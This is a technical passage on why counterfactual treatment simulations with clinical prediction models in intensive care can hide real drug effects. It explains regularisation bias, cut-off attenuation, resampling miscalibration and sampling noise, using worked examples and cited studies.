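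According to *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference*, the error from regularisation passes directly into the estimated effect and shrinks more slowly than sampling error as the number of patients grows. A confidence interval that allows only for sampling error can therefore be narrow and still miss the true effect.

An analyst might exempt the drug from the penalty, but the penalty on the other variables can still distort its effect. *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) introduced the name "regularization-induced confounding" for this. If the model shrinks the coefficient of a confounder such as severity too far, the drug variable picks up part of severity's effect. With one confounder in a linear model, the bias is

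bias = (severity gap between treated and untreated) × (effect of severity on risk) × (share of severity's coefficient that the penalty removes)

Suppose treated patients are on average one unit sicker, each unit of severity adds 4 percentage points to the risk, and the penalty halves the coefficient on severity. The bias is 1 × 4 × 0.5 = +2 points, so a drug that lowers the risk by 2 points has a simulated effect of zero, even though severity is recorded and the model has the right form.

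Hahn and colleagues show that flexible models have the same problem. They simulated 200 datasets of 250 patients each, in which patients with a worse outlook were more likely to get the drug. BART, which adds up many small decision trees and usually predicts well, had an average bias of 0.27 when the true effect was 1. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 65% of the time. Adding each patient's estimated probability of treatment as an extra variable, along with some changes to the model, cut the bias to 0.14 and raised coverage to 95%. They designed the example to be hard for trees, so the size of the bias is not typical.

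This bias can also exaggerate an effect. If a drug raises the risk and sicker patients are more likely to get it, their severity makes the drug look more harmful than it is. The penalty on the drug's coefficient makes it look less harmful, so the two errors can partly cancel.

### When the record already predicts the treatment

Ignoring a treatment increases a model's prediction error by an amount that depends on p(x) × (1 − p(x)). This product is largest when half of similar patients get the treatment and falls towards zero when nearly all or nearly none do. Suppose a hospital follows a protocol, so that half the patients in the example have a 95% chance of getting the drug and the other half have a 5% chance. The product drops from 0.25 to 0.0475, and the drug's share of the variance drops from 0.3% to less than 0.1%, even though the drug benefits patients as much as before.

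Many ICU treatments follow from the patient's condition. Lyu and colleagues used their simulator to predict which patients would get a vasopressor order within an hour of a low blood pressure reading, and it reached an AUROC of 0.935. Its predictions for individual patients are well short of certain, but this result means that much of the information in the order is already in the record.

Robotics researchers have written down the extreme case. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, consider a model that should predict the next state s′ from the current state s and an action a. If T is the true behaviour of the system and π(a | s) is how often the recorded operator chose action a in state s, then the recordings follow, on average,

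T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

If clinicians almost always gave the same treatment to patients in a given state, a model can fit the records by learning the average outcome for that state without using the treatment information it receives. Its predictions then stay the same when the simulated treatment changes, so it shows no effect even if the treatment works.

In one example, a robot pushes a block to a target. In the recordings used for training, the robot nearly always moved towards the block when it was far away. The model's predictions therefore changed little when it was given other movements from those positions, and it did badly when the task was to avoid the block. The training data contained all the positions and movements, but rarely in those combinations. A model of patients could fail in the same way. It may learn how patients with low blood pressure typically do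 under usual care, which often includes a vasopressor, and predict roughly that outcome whether the analyst switches the vasopressor on or off.

Where a few similar patients were untreated, a suitable method might still recover the effect, but learning it improves an ordinary outcome model's predictions even less than usual. Regularisation adds to the problem. *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2022) notes that a single model's penalty is chosen to predict well across the whole population, which may bias the estimated effect towards zero where treated and untreated patients overlap poorly.

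### One ventilator setting or all of them

The analyst can also cause a false null by changing too little of the record, because ICU treatments often appear as several related entries. *Intervention Granularity Matters* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 945,707 patient-hours in MIMIC-IV and found 20 entries about dialysis that appeared only during dialysis hours. Drugs that support blood pressure had an additional entry for their combined dose, converted to a common unit. An analyst who deletes one of those drugs without updating the total gives the model a contradictory record.

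Even a simple model can wrongly show little or no effect when a treatment is recorded as several entries that always appear together. Suppose a treatment lowers the risk by 2 percentage points and is always recorded as the same 20 entries. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, so it divides the effect evenly among the entries. Twenty coefficients of size 0.1 have a sum of squares of 0.2, compared with 4 for a single coefficient of size 2. If the penalty is light, switching all 20 entries changes the predicted risk by about 2 points, but switching only one changes it by about 0.1.

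Wang and colleagues studied 1,019 occasions when a patient started on a ventilator. Their model reads the previous 24 hours of a patient's condition and treatment and predicts the patient's state in the next hour, in the form of 4,096 numbers. For each patient they found another whose previous 24 hours were most similar, and copied ventilator settings from that patient's record. One version copied a single setting and another copied all the available settings. They then measured how far each change moved the prediction, relative to the size of the original prediction:

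| Setting | Change in prediction, this setting only | Change in prediction, all settings |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen concentration | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| Pressure between breaths | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Breathing rate | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Volume of each breath | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Ventilator mode | 4.2% | 6.6% |

Changing the full bundle moved the prediction further than changing a single setting in 71% to 90% of cases, depending on the setting. Some of this difference could reflect a bigger change to the input. After the researchers adjusted for that, the bundle still moved the prediction further, by 14% to 61% of the single-setting response.

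The experiment measures how much the prediction changes but not whether the change is correct, and a larger change could move the prediction further from what would really have happened. Both versions also keep the patient on the ventilator, so neither estimates the effect of ventilation itself. Hours with only one recorded setting do occur in the data, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment did not test edits that never occur in real care. Still, the results are a good reason not to interpret a small response to one setting as a small treatment effect.

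### Do doctors' actions help predict the course of sepsis?

An earlier study, *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024), tested whether information about treatment improves ICU models' predictions. The researchers wanted to explain why computer-generated treatment plans for sepsis often look wrong to doctors, and they suspected that the records contain too little variety in treatment to learn from. If doctors treat similar patients differently and this affects how the patients do, a model given information about treatment should predict better than one without it.

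The study used records of 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU, covering about two million patient-hours. Its models predicted the change in three severity scores 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. Some models received both the patient's condition and the doses of fluids and vasopressors over the coming hours, some received only the condition, and some received only the doses. The researchers trained three models for each combination of score, time horizon and inputs, which made 81 models. They tested each one with the real doses, all doses set to zero, the doses shuffled at random, and every dose set to the average.

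The error was almost the same with real, zero and shuffled doses, varying by no more than 0.05 standard deviations for two of the scores and 0.1 for SOFA, a score of organ failure. Models trained with the doses predicted about as well as models trained without them. Only the average doses clearly raised the error, probably because hardly any patient gets a steady amount of both fluids and vasopressors.

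One explanation is that the doses varied too little or made little difference. To check how much they varied, Park and colleagues trained other models to predict the doses from the patient's condition. These predictions were poor, especially for fluids and for doses several hours ahead, which suggests that doctors treated similar patients differently. But a weak model of doctors' decisions would also predict poorly, and theirs handled the wide range of fluid doses poorly. Park and colleagues concluded that the differences in dose were too small to measurably affect outcomes, which is possible because a range of doses may work equally well for the same patient.

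Park and colleagues also consider the other explanation, that the models failed to learn what the doses do. The test could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose a dose one standard deviation higher than expected changes a severity score by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the error without the dose is 1.00, knowing the dose reduces it only to √(1 − 0.2²) = 0.98. That reduction is well within the 0.05 range that they treated as almost constant.

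The doses should also have improved the predictions for reasons unrelated to their effects on patients. They came from the hours after the prediction, and a rising vasopressor dose is a sign that a patient is getting worse. SOFA also awards points for vasopressor doses, so future doses partly determine the score by definition. A model that gained almost nothing from them probably failed to use information they contained.

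The models trained only on doses did about as well as the models that also had the patient's condition. Park and colleagues take this to mean that the doses and the patient's condition contain much the same information. It could also mean that the models learned little from either, in which case we can conclude little about the treatment from the fact that adding doses didn't improve their predictions.

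The study is only weak evidence that fluids and vasopressors make little difference in sepsis. It is more likely that these models were poor at detecting whether they do. All the models used the same hourly summaries of the same two treatments, and Park and colleagues suggest that a more clinical description of treatment might help. Some evidence does count against blaming the models, because the average doses changed their predictions, and the linear models, recurrent networks and boosted trees that the researchers also tried did no better.

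Lyu and colleagues also found, with a newer simulator, that adding the treatment a patient received did not improve forecasts. *ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) added drug responses of known size to real ICU records, so there was an effect to find. None of 16 standard methods did better than predicting no effect for a dosing plan that no patient had received. However, a method given the general form of the responses recovered part of the effect from the same records.

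## What happens when the outcome is rare and the model misses most cases?

So far, the simulated effect has been a difference between two predicted probabilities. Some analysts instead convert each prediction to a yes or no and count the predicted events with and without the treatment. If the event is rare, the two counts can be almost the same even when the model has captured the treatment's benefit.

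### Why most of the errors are missed cases

In the running example, 300 of 10,000 patients have the complication. A model that predicts "no complication" for everyone is right 97% of the time but misses all 300. A model that has learned something useful can be less accurate. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography dataset on which a decision tree was right about 97% of the time, when always giving the more common answer would have been right 97.68% of the time.

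A model can miss most cases of a rare outcome because of the cut-off it uses to flag patients. If a patient's risk is r, flagging that patient is a mistake with probability 1 − r, and not flagging is a mistake with probability r. A model therefore makes the fewest mistakes by flagging only patients whose risk is above 50%, and many software packages use that cut-off by default. Few patients reach it when the outcome is rare. If the average risk is 3%, fewer than 6% of patients can have a risk above 50%, because 6% of patients at that level would push the average above 3% on their own. In practice the share is usually much smaller.

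When a model misses most cases of a rare outcome, its errors are mostly false negatives. Suppose the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, the model flags patients whose risk is above 50%, and it catches 30 of the 300 cases. More than half of the flagged patients must have the complication, so there are fewer than 30 false positives. The model misses the other 270 cases, so at least nine in ten of its errors are false negatives.

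### Two predictions on the same side of the cut-off

If the drug halves a patient's risk from 4% to 2% and the model predicts both figures correctly, a cut-off of 50% still turns both predictions into "no complication", so the simulated effect for this patient is zero. It is also zero for the 71-year-old with failing kidneys, whose predicted risk falls from 9.6% to 5.0%.

The simulation counts only patients whose predicted risk crosses the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, a fall from 51% to 49% counts as one complication prevented, while a fall from 49% to 1% counts as none. The result can therefore depend more on the cut-off than on the drug. If 10,000 patients each had a risk of 4% without the drug and 2% with it, the drug would prevent about 200 complications. The simulation would show 10,000 prevented with a cut-off of 3%, and none with a cut-off of 1% or 50%.

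### How a 2-point effect becomes 0.18 points

Real patients have a range of risks, so some of them do cross the cut-off. Epidemiologists have a formula for how much of an effect remains when a test or a record gets some outcomes wrong, and it also applies to a model's yes-or-no predictions if their errors are unrelated to treatment. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, start from the share of people with a positive result:

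share flagged = sensitivity × risk + (1 − specificity) × (1 − risk)

The first term is the cases that the model catches, and the second is the false alarms. We can write this once for the risk with the drug and once for the risk without it, and subtract. If sensitivity and specificity are the same both times, the result simplifies to

difference in share flagged = true difference in risk × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

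Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 99%, and the analyst simulates all 10,000 patients both ways:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would have the complication | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged among them (10%) | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged among the others (1%) | 96 | 98 |
| All flagged | 136 | 118 |

The drug prevents 200 complications, but the number of flagged patients falls by only 18. The true effect of 2 percentage points appears as 0.18 points, which is 2 × (0.10 + 0.99 − 1).

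The measured treatment effect shrinks much less when the outcome is common and the errors are moderate. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes a hypothetical trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of control patients respond. A questionnaire with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would show a difference of 32 percentage points instead of 40.

The relative effect shrinks too, mainly because of the false alarms. The drug halves the risk, but the flagged group is only 13% smaller with it. With no false alarms, the counts would be 40 and 20, and the relative effect would be correct even though the model missed nine cases in ten. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports the same pattern in simulated data. When specificity was perfect and sensitivity was the same in both groups,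 the estimated odds ratio was off by only 1% to 3%. When specificity was 99%, the estimates were always biased towards no effect, by 8% to 38%. If the outcome is rare, even a 1% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correctly flagged cases.

Edwards and colleagues reverse the loss by dividing the observed difference by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Here that gives 0.18 ÷ 0.09 = 2 points, the true effect. But dividing by 0.09 multiplies any noise in the estimate by about 11, and small errors in the assumed sensitivity and specificity can change the result a great deal. In their example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, and the corrected figure was 2.4%. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, partly because the study that measured the test's specificity included only 32 people without HIV.

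### When the errors depend on the treatment

The calculation above is a favourable case because it assumes that the model has learned what the drug does. The drug prevents the complication in 200 patients. The model must then flag those patients at its rate for healthy patients (2 of 200) instead of its rate for cases (20 of 200), which accounts for the whole difference of 18.

A model that ignores the drug flags the same 136 patients both ways, so the difference is zero. Half of the 40 cases it had caught are no longer cases once the drug has prevented their complications, and these 20 patients become false alarms. Specificity falls from 99.00% to 98.82%, a change that few analysts would notice, and it wipes out the effect. Slightly different errors can reverse the effect or invent one. In every row below, the model flags 136 patients without the drug, and its sensitivity is 10% both with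 and without it:

| | Real cases with the drug | Specificity with the drug | Flagged with the drug | Simulated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug, same errors | 200 | 99.00% | 118 | −0.18 |
| Useful drug, model ignores it | 200 | 98.82% | 136 | 0.00 |
| Useful drug, more false alarms | 200 | 98.60% | 157 | +0.21 |
| Useless drug, fewer false alarms | 400 | 99.20% | 117 | −0.19 |

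The useless drug in the last row looks as good as the useful one in the first. In intensive care, a model may produce more false alarms when the treatment is switched on in the simulation, because it can associate a treatment order with severe illness.

Errors in sensitivity can also bias the result in either direction. In the vaccine simulations, the estimated odds ratio was 9% too high when the test caught 97.5% of cases among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated. When the two figures were swapped, it was 4% too low.

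An analyst who knew the model's sensitivity and specificity in both the treated and untreated groups could solve this by correcting each group separately, using the formula from Edwards and colleagues. In a what-if simulation, however, the analyst cannot get those figures from the records for the treatment a patient did not receive.

### A trauma model that misses three cases in four

*A Machine Learning Trauma Triage Model for Critical Care Transport* (Weidman, Malakouti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with low sensitivity despite a respectable AUROC. It uses monitor signals from 2,809 injured patients flown to hospital by a medical transport service. The researchers divided the first 15 minutes of care into two-minute windows and predicted whether the crew would carry out a lifesaving intervention, such as opening the airway or giving blood, immediately after each one. An intervention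 followed 6.0% of the 15,088 windows.

The model's AUROC was 0.81. The researchers chose a cut-off that flagged about as many windows as there were interventions, which gave a sensitivity of 26.8% and a specificity of 96.0%. By these figures, the model missed about 670 of the 910 interventions and raised about 570 false alarms. It was right for about 92% of the windows, while always predicting "no intervention" would have been right for 94%.

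Weidman and colleagues did not simulate any treatments. If an analyst did so with predictions of this quality, and the errors were unrelated to treatment, 23% of a true effect would remain. For the rarer interventions, which the researchers modelled separately, almost nothing would:

| Intervention | Share of windows | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of a true effect that would remain |
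|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 6.0% | 0.81 | 26.8% | 96.0% | 23% |
| Airway | 3.5% | 0.91 | 27.7% | 97.1% | 25% |
| Blood transfusion | 0.7% | 0.78 | 4.0% | 99.4% | 3% |
| Vasopressor | 0.5% | 0.82 | 6.4% | 99.6% | 6% |
| Chest procedure | 0.3% | 0.68 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0% |

The model for vasopressors has about the same AUROC as the model for all interventions, but its yes-or-no predictions would preserve only about a quarter as much of an effect. The figures for the rarest interventions are uncertain because they rest on as few as 40 events.

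### Comparing probabilities instead

The simplest remedy is to leave out the cut-off and subtract the predicted probabilities directly, as g-computation does. This still fails if the model shrank the drug's effect during training or if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

A good AUROC does not guarantee such probabilities. In *Comparison of correctly and incorrectly classified patients for in-hospital mortality prediction*, Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of model on eICU data, in which 10.5% of the selected patients died. Two models built from decision trees ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.870, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.068 and 0.238. Predicting a 10.5% risk for every patient would have scored 0.094. The second model's probabilities were therefore much less accurate than that constant prediction,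 and there would be little reason to trust the size of a difference between two of its probabilities.

Analysts who need a yes-or-no prediction can lower the cut-off. Weidman and colleagues did this to predict whether each patient would need at least one intervention during the 15 minutes. Sensitivity rose to 78.7% and specificity fell to 65.1%, so 44% of an effect would remain under the formula. At this cut-off, the model missed 131 patients who got an intervention and flagged 764 who did not.

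Stenwig and colleagues chose the cut-off with the highest Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This index is also the factor in the attenuation formula, so their cut-off preserves as much of the effect as possible if errors are unrelated to treatment. They retrained their models 100 times on different splits of the data and grouped patients by how consistent their predictions were. The models consistently missed the deaths of 0.9% of patients and consistently raised false alarms for 11.3%. For another 22.5%, predictions varied too much between models and training runs to fit either group. If retraining alone can change a patient's label, a change of label after simulating a treatment is weak evidence that the treatment had any effect.

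### Training on a balanced sample

Another common response is to change the training data so that a larger share of the patients have the complication. Undersampling discards patients without the complication until the two groups are equal in size, and oversampling duplicates patients with it. SMOTE, a popular form of oversampling, creates artificial cases whose measurements lie between those of two similar real ones. Reweighting instead leaves the data unchanged and gives errors on patients with the complication more weight during training.

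All of these teach the model that the complication is more common than it is. In the example, there are 97 patients without the complication for every 3 with it, so balancing the groups multiplies the odds of the complication by 97 ÷ 3, or about 32. (The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk.) A model that fits the balanced data perfectly then gives these predictions:

| | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Difference (points) |
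|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patient, true risk | 4% | 2% | −2 |
| Typical patient, balanced data | 57% | 40% | −18 |
| Very sick patient, true risk | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| Very sick patient, balanced data | 98% | 96% | −2 |

The simulated benefit is almost nine times too large for the typical patient and about eight times too small for the very sick patient. The typical patient's label also changes from "yes" to "no", because a 50% cut-off on the balanced data is equivalent to a 3% cut-off on the original data. Balancing therefore avoids the zero, but the difference it produces has no direct meaning.

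Balancing does similar damage to real models. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten clinical prediction tasks with and without it. Balancing hardly changed AUROC but typically raised the Brier score by 0.03 to 0.08. In a model of death within 48 hours for ICU patients, where 4.6% of patient-days had that outcome, undersampling raised the score from 0.034 to 0.155, which is worse than the 0.044 from predicting 4.6% every time. Undersampling did improve the ranking in one task, predicting low blood sugar in eICU, where AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score also rose, from 0.016 to 0.118.

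Studies disagree about how well recalibration corrects predicted risks after resampling. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets. In the most unbalanced dataset, which had 70 negative cases for each positive one, undersampling increased the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.8 to 39.5 percentage points. SMOTE added only about 0.9 points on average across the datasets. Liu found that one recalibration step, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, eliminated the added error. Andersen and colleagues cite an earlier simulation study in which standard recalibration did not fully correct it, and they recommend training on the original data and moving the cut-off if higher sensitivity is the goal.

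Even successful recalibration cannot restore a missing treatment effect. It applies the same rule to every raw prediction, so if the model gives a patient the same raw prediction with and without the drug, the corrected predictions are also the same. Recalibration can also remove a small effect that the model had learned. One common method, isotonic regression, fits a curve made of flat steps, and a patient's slightly different predictions with and without the drug can fall on the same step.

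Analysts can also miss this miscalibration if they balance the whole dataset before setting some of it aside for testing. The test patients then have the same artificial event rate as the training patients, so predictions that are far too high for real patients can look well calibrated. Intharah and colleagues estimated from a random sample of studies that used SMOTE that 37% of applications balance the data before splitting it.

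### Counting events in 50 futures

Generative event models don't need a cut-off either, but counting events in simulated futures is noisy when the event is rare. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), for instance, describes a model that estimates each patient's risk from 50 futures. If the model's true probability for a patient is p and the number of futures is K, the standard error of the estimate is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) ÷ K )

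With a risk of p = 4% and K = 50 simulated futures, the standard error of the estimated risk is 2.8 percentage points, which is larger than the drug's effect of 2 points. The chance that none of the 50 futures contains the complication is 13% without the drug and 36% with it, when the risk is 2%. If the two sets of futures are independent draws, the treated set will contain at least as many complications as the untreated set about 39% of the time. For one patient, a simulation that shows no benefit is therefore almost uninformative, even if the model predicts the drug's effect perfectly.

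The noise also makes it hard to rank patients. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an outcome that affects one patient in 10,000. More than 90% of the time, a patient at ten times the average risk will score no higher than an average patient, even with 100 simulated futures each, because usually neither has the event in any of them.

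Running more futures helps slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many. Solo and colleagues use the probabilities that the model computes along the way instead. Ordinary counting uses these only to draw each next event and then discards them. In one of their two methods, the computer forbids the outcome, lets the future continue without it, and records the probability pₜ that the outcome would have had at each step t. The risk for that future is

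risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A simulated future with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 1% gives a risk of about 4%, whereas simple counting would give either 0 or 1. If these risks had a standard deviation of 2 points between futures, the standard error over 50 futures would be 0.28 points, compared with 2.8 with counting. On 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV and data from Chicago, the two methods typically matched the accuracy of 100 ordinary futures with about a third of the computation. For two of the rarest outcomes in MIMIC-IV, they needed less than an eightieth of the computation.

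*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling. Its model takes a patient's history and a question, such as whether the patient will die before discharge, and returns a probability directly. On MIMIC-IV, its AUROC was on average 14.3% higher than that of a model counting events in 20 sampled futures, and the advantage was largest for rare outcomes. Some of that gain may come from training the model on the questions rather than from removing sampling noise.

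Averaging over patients also reduces noise, but it does not correct the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, simulated 16 futures for each of 670 ICU patients. Using 16 futures instead of one cut the sampling error of the group's results by a factor of four, as the formula predicts. Yet breathing support started within 14 days in 44.2% of simulated cases, compared with 29.7% of real ones, and the predicted ICU death rate was 5.3%, compared with an actual rate of 7.6%. With 10,720 futures, sampling noise in the death rate is at most about 0.2 percentage points, so an estimate can be very precise and still be wrong by more than the effect of a useful drug.

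### Dangerous vital signs and a low predicted risk

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that predict death in hospital respond when a patient's condition becomes dangerous. They trained the models on 48-hour records from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. Of the 21,139 stays, 13.2% ended in death. After calibrating the models, they set the alert cut-off at 22% for the main comparison, so the default of 50% cannot explain the results.

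The researchers took the records of five survivors with healthy readings, moved one or more vital signs into a dangerous range, left the rest unchanged, and ran the models again. A what-if simulation edits a record in the same way, but changes the treatment instead of a vital sign. In a separate test, the researchers built 12 cases in which vital signs worsened over the 48 hours. The table gives the share of dangerous cases that triggered an alert. An LSTM is a neural network that processes the record hour by hour, and the channel-wise version first processes each measurement separately.

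| | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abnormal vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several abnormal vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Worsening vital signs (12 cases) | 33% | 67% | 33% |

The models missed cases for different reasons. When a patient breathed dangerously fast, the channel-wise network raised the predicted risk to about 5% on average, which is so far below the alert level that only a comparison of probabilities would show the change. When blood sugar or oxygen became abnormal, its prediction hardly changed, so no choice of cut-off would help. With six vital signs dangerously high at once, logistic regression predicted a lower risk than for the healthy patient in every case. It also can't treat both very low and very high values of a measurement as dangerous, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as that measurement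 increases.

Reweighting, SMOTE and a method related to SMOTE made little difference, and sometimes made the response worse. Pias and colleagues argue that these methods can only reuse the deaths already in the data, which cover few of the ways a patient can become critically ill. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, responded to more of the changes but still missed very slow breathing and very high temperatures.

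The test is harsh, and some of the low predictions may be reasonable. A patient who breathes dangerously fast for two days while every other reading stays healthy is very unusual, and the training data contained little like it. By the researchers' measure, the cases with several abnormal signs were almost three times as far from the training data as ordinary test patients. None of these invented patients had a real outcome. The researchers used published ranges for vital signs to label nearly all the cases as deaths or survivals, and doctors reviewed only 18 of them.

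The flat responses are still a warning for treatment simulations, because the analyst makes the same kind of edit and may also create patients unlike any in the records. If someone used the channel-wise network to simulate a treatment that corrects dangerously low blood sugar by changing only the blood sugar values, the predicted risk of death would barely change, even if the treatment saved lives.

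## How much does the model's accuracy tell us about its treatment effects?

A model can predict badly for two reasons, and only one of them biases the simulated treatment effect. Poor accuracy is therefore a reason to question a simulation that finds no effect, but not enough to dismiss it. *An Evaluation Toolkit to Guide Model Selection and Cohort Definition* (Shimoni, Karavani and colleagues, 2019) takes the common view that a model that predicts the observed outcomes badly is also a bad causal model, which is too strong. It also notes, correctly, that a model that predicts them well may or may not be a good causal model.

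### Unpredictable outcomes and badly fitting models

Suppose a patient's true risk of a complication is 4%. The complication either occurs or it doesn't, so even a forecast of exactly 4% has an expected squared error of 0.0384, and no model with the same record can do better. Over all patients, a model's error has two parts:

mean squared error = mean of m(x, a) × (1 − m(x, a)) + mean of (f(x, a) − m(x, a))²

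The first part is irreducible, meaning it would remain even if the model were perfect, because it depends on the patients and on what the record contains. The second part is misfit, the gap between the model f and the true risk m. Only misfit can make the simulated effect differ from m(x, 1) − m(x, 0).

The running example shows how little the total reveals. A coin toss decides which 5,000 of the 10,000 patients get the drug. Let a tenth of the patients have failing kidneys, with a risk of 16% without the drug and 8% with it. For the rest, the risks are 2.7% and 1.3%. The averages are still 4% and 2%. Now compare four models that each make the best possible use of their inputs:

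| Inputs to the model | AUROC | Brier score | Simulated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (3% for everyone) | 0.50 | 0.0291 | 0 |
| Drug only | 0.59 | 0.0290 | −2 |
| Kidney failure only | 0.65 | 0.0282 | 0 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.0280 | −2 |

The last model gives every patient's exact risk, and its simulated effects are correct. Its AUROC of 0.70 is the highest possible with these data, though many reviewers would consider it mediocre.

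The model with only the drug as input ranks patients barely better than chance, and with a cut-off of 50% it would miss every case. But its estimate of the average effect is unbiased, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.7 points. This estimate is the same comparison of two event rates that a randomised trial reports, and nobody rejects a trial because treatment assignment alone can't predict which patients will fall ill. The model with only kidney failure as input is more accurate, but its estimate of the drug's effect is zero.

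The drug-only model fits badly, since it predicts a 4% risk for an untreated patient with failing kidneys when the true risk is 16%. These errors cancel in the average because the coin toss puts the same share of such patients in each group. If doctors gave the drug to 90% of patients with failing kidneys and 40% of the others, the errors would no longer cancel, and the same model would simulate a reduction of only 0.2 points. Low accuracy is a serious warning when the model lacks a variable that affects both treatment and outcome, as ICU models often do. It matters much less when the outcome depends on events that nobody could have foreseen when treatment was chosen.

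Accuracy scores alone can't show whether a model is poor or the outcome is hard to predict. An AUROC of 0.70 could come from a perfect model of an outcome that is hard to predict or from a poor model of one that is easy. If two models make predictions for the same patients, the irreducible part of the error is the same for both, so the difference in their Brier scores estimates the difference in their misfit. But this doesn't show how far the better model's predictions are from the patients' true risks.

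### A better predictor with a worse effect

Some accurate simulators get even the effects of well-understood drugs wrong. In Doutreligne and Varoquaux's example, a random forest predicted deaths better than a linear model but estimated the treatment effect worse, because its predictions for the few untreated patients among the sickest were biased towards the outcomes of the many treated ones.

A model can predict risk more accurately than another and still simulate a treatment's effect less accurately. Suppose 95% of the sickest patients get a treatment that lowers their risk of death from 40% to 20%. A forest that doesn't separate treated from untreated patients predicts the group's average risk, 21%, for everyone. Its prediction is off by 1 point for treated patients and 19 points for untreated patients, so its misfit is 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.19² = 0.0019. A straight-line model that puts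 every risk 5 points too high has a larger misfit, 0.05² = 0.0025, but it simulates the correct 20-point reduction, while the forest simulates no effect.

Simple models aren't safer in general. In the data on delays before intensive care in *Indication bias*, the logistic regression failed to reproduce the high risk of patients admitted immediately, while the more flexible model reproduced it. The accuracy of simulated treatment effects depends on how well a model generalizes from treated patients to similar untreated ones and back, which ordinary test scores hardly measure.

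### How much error a good score allows

One remedy is to give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1/p(x) and each untreated patient a weight of 1/(1 − p(x)), where p(x) is again the probability of treatment. The few untreated patients among the sickest then count twenty times each. With these weights, the forest's misfit in the invented example is 0.01² + 0.19² = 0.036 and the straight-line model's is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, so the straight-line model now fits better.

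In the 2023 preprint of their study, Doutreligne and Varoquaux prove that this reweighted error limits how wrong the simulated effects can be:

mean of (simulated effect − true effect)² ≤ 2 × (reweighted squared error − irreducible error in both arms)

The left side averages over patients, so it covers errors in individual effects as well as in the average effect. The proof applies the inequality (e₁ − e₀)² ≤ 2 × (e₁² + e₀²) to each patient. The weights let the analyst estimate the right side from outcomes doctors recorded.

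The bound is loose compared with the effects ICU researchers look for. Suppose the model's misfit is only 0.0005 in each arm, which would raise the best possible Brier score in the kidney example from 0.0280 to 0.0285. The bound then allows a mean squared effect error of 2 × (0.0005 + 0.0005) = 0.002. Its square root is 0.045, so a typical error in a patient's simulated effect could be as large as 4.5 percentage points, more than twice the drug's average effect. With 10,000 test patients, the Brier score has a standard error of about 0.0015, three times the misfit in each arm.

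A model's error can be as large as the bound allows. The kidney-only model has a misfit of 0.0002 in each arm, which gives a bound of 2.8 points on its root-mean-square error. Its actual error is exactly that large, with errors of 8 points for patients with failing kidneys and 1.3 for the others. The drug-only model has five times the misfit and a bound of 6.3 points, but its actual error is 2.0 points for individual patients and zero for the average effect. A good reweighted score rules out large errors only if it is very close to the irreducible error, which is unknown for real patients.

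### Selecting a model by its R-risk

Even with the weights, the squared error doesn't distinguish mistakes that cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other from mistakes that add up. In the kidney example, everyone has the same chance of treatment, so the weights change nothing. An analyst who used the reweighted error to choose between the two one-input models would still pick the one that finds no effect.

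The R-risk, which rests on the Robinson decomposition, scores the simulated effect more directly:

R-risk = mean of [ outcome − prediction from x alone − (a − p(x)) × simulated effect(x) ]²

To compute it, the analyst fits two helper models, one that predicts the outcome without using the treatment and one that predicts who gets treated. The outcome model under test enters only through its simulated effects. Doutreligne and Varoquaux show that, when the helper models are right,

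R-risk = mean of [ p(x) × (1 − p(x)) × (simulated effect(x) − true effect(x))² ] + noise

The noise is the same for every candidate model, so a lower R-risk means more accurate treatment effects, at least where similar patients got different treatments. In the kidney example, the first term is 0.0001 for the drug-only model and 0.0002 for the kidney-only model. Ordinary misfit reverses that ranking, at 0.0010 for the drug-only model and 0.0002 for the kidney-only model. But the gap in R-risk is so small that, with 1,000 test patients, chance would reverse it about one time in six.

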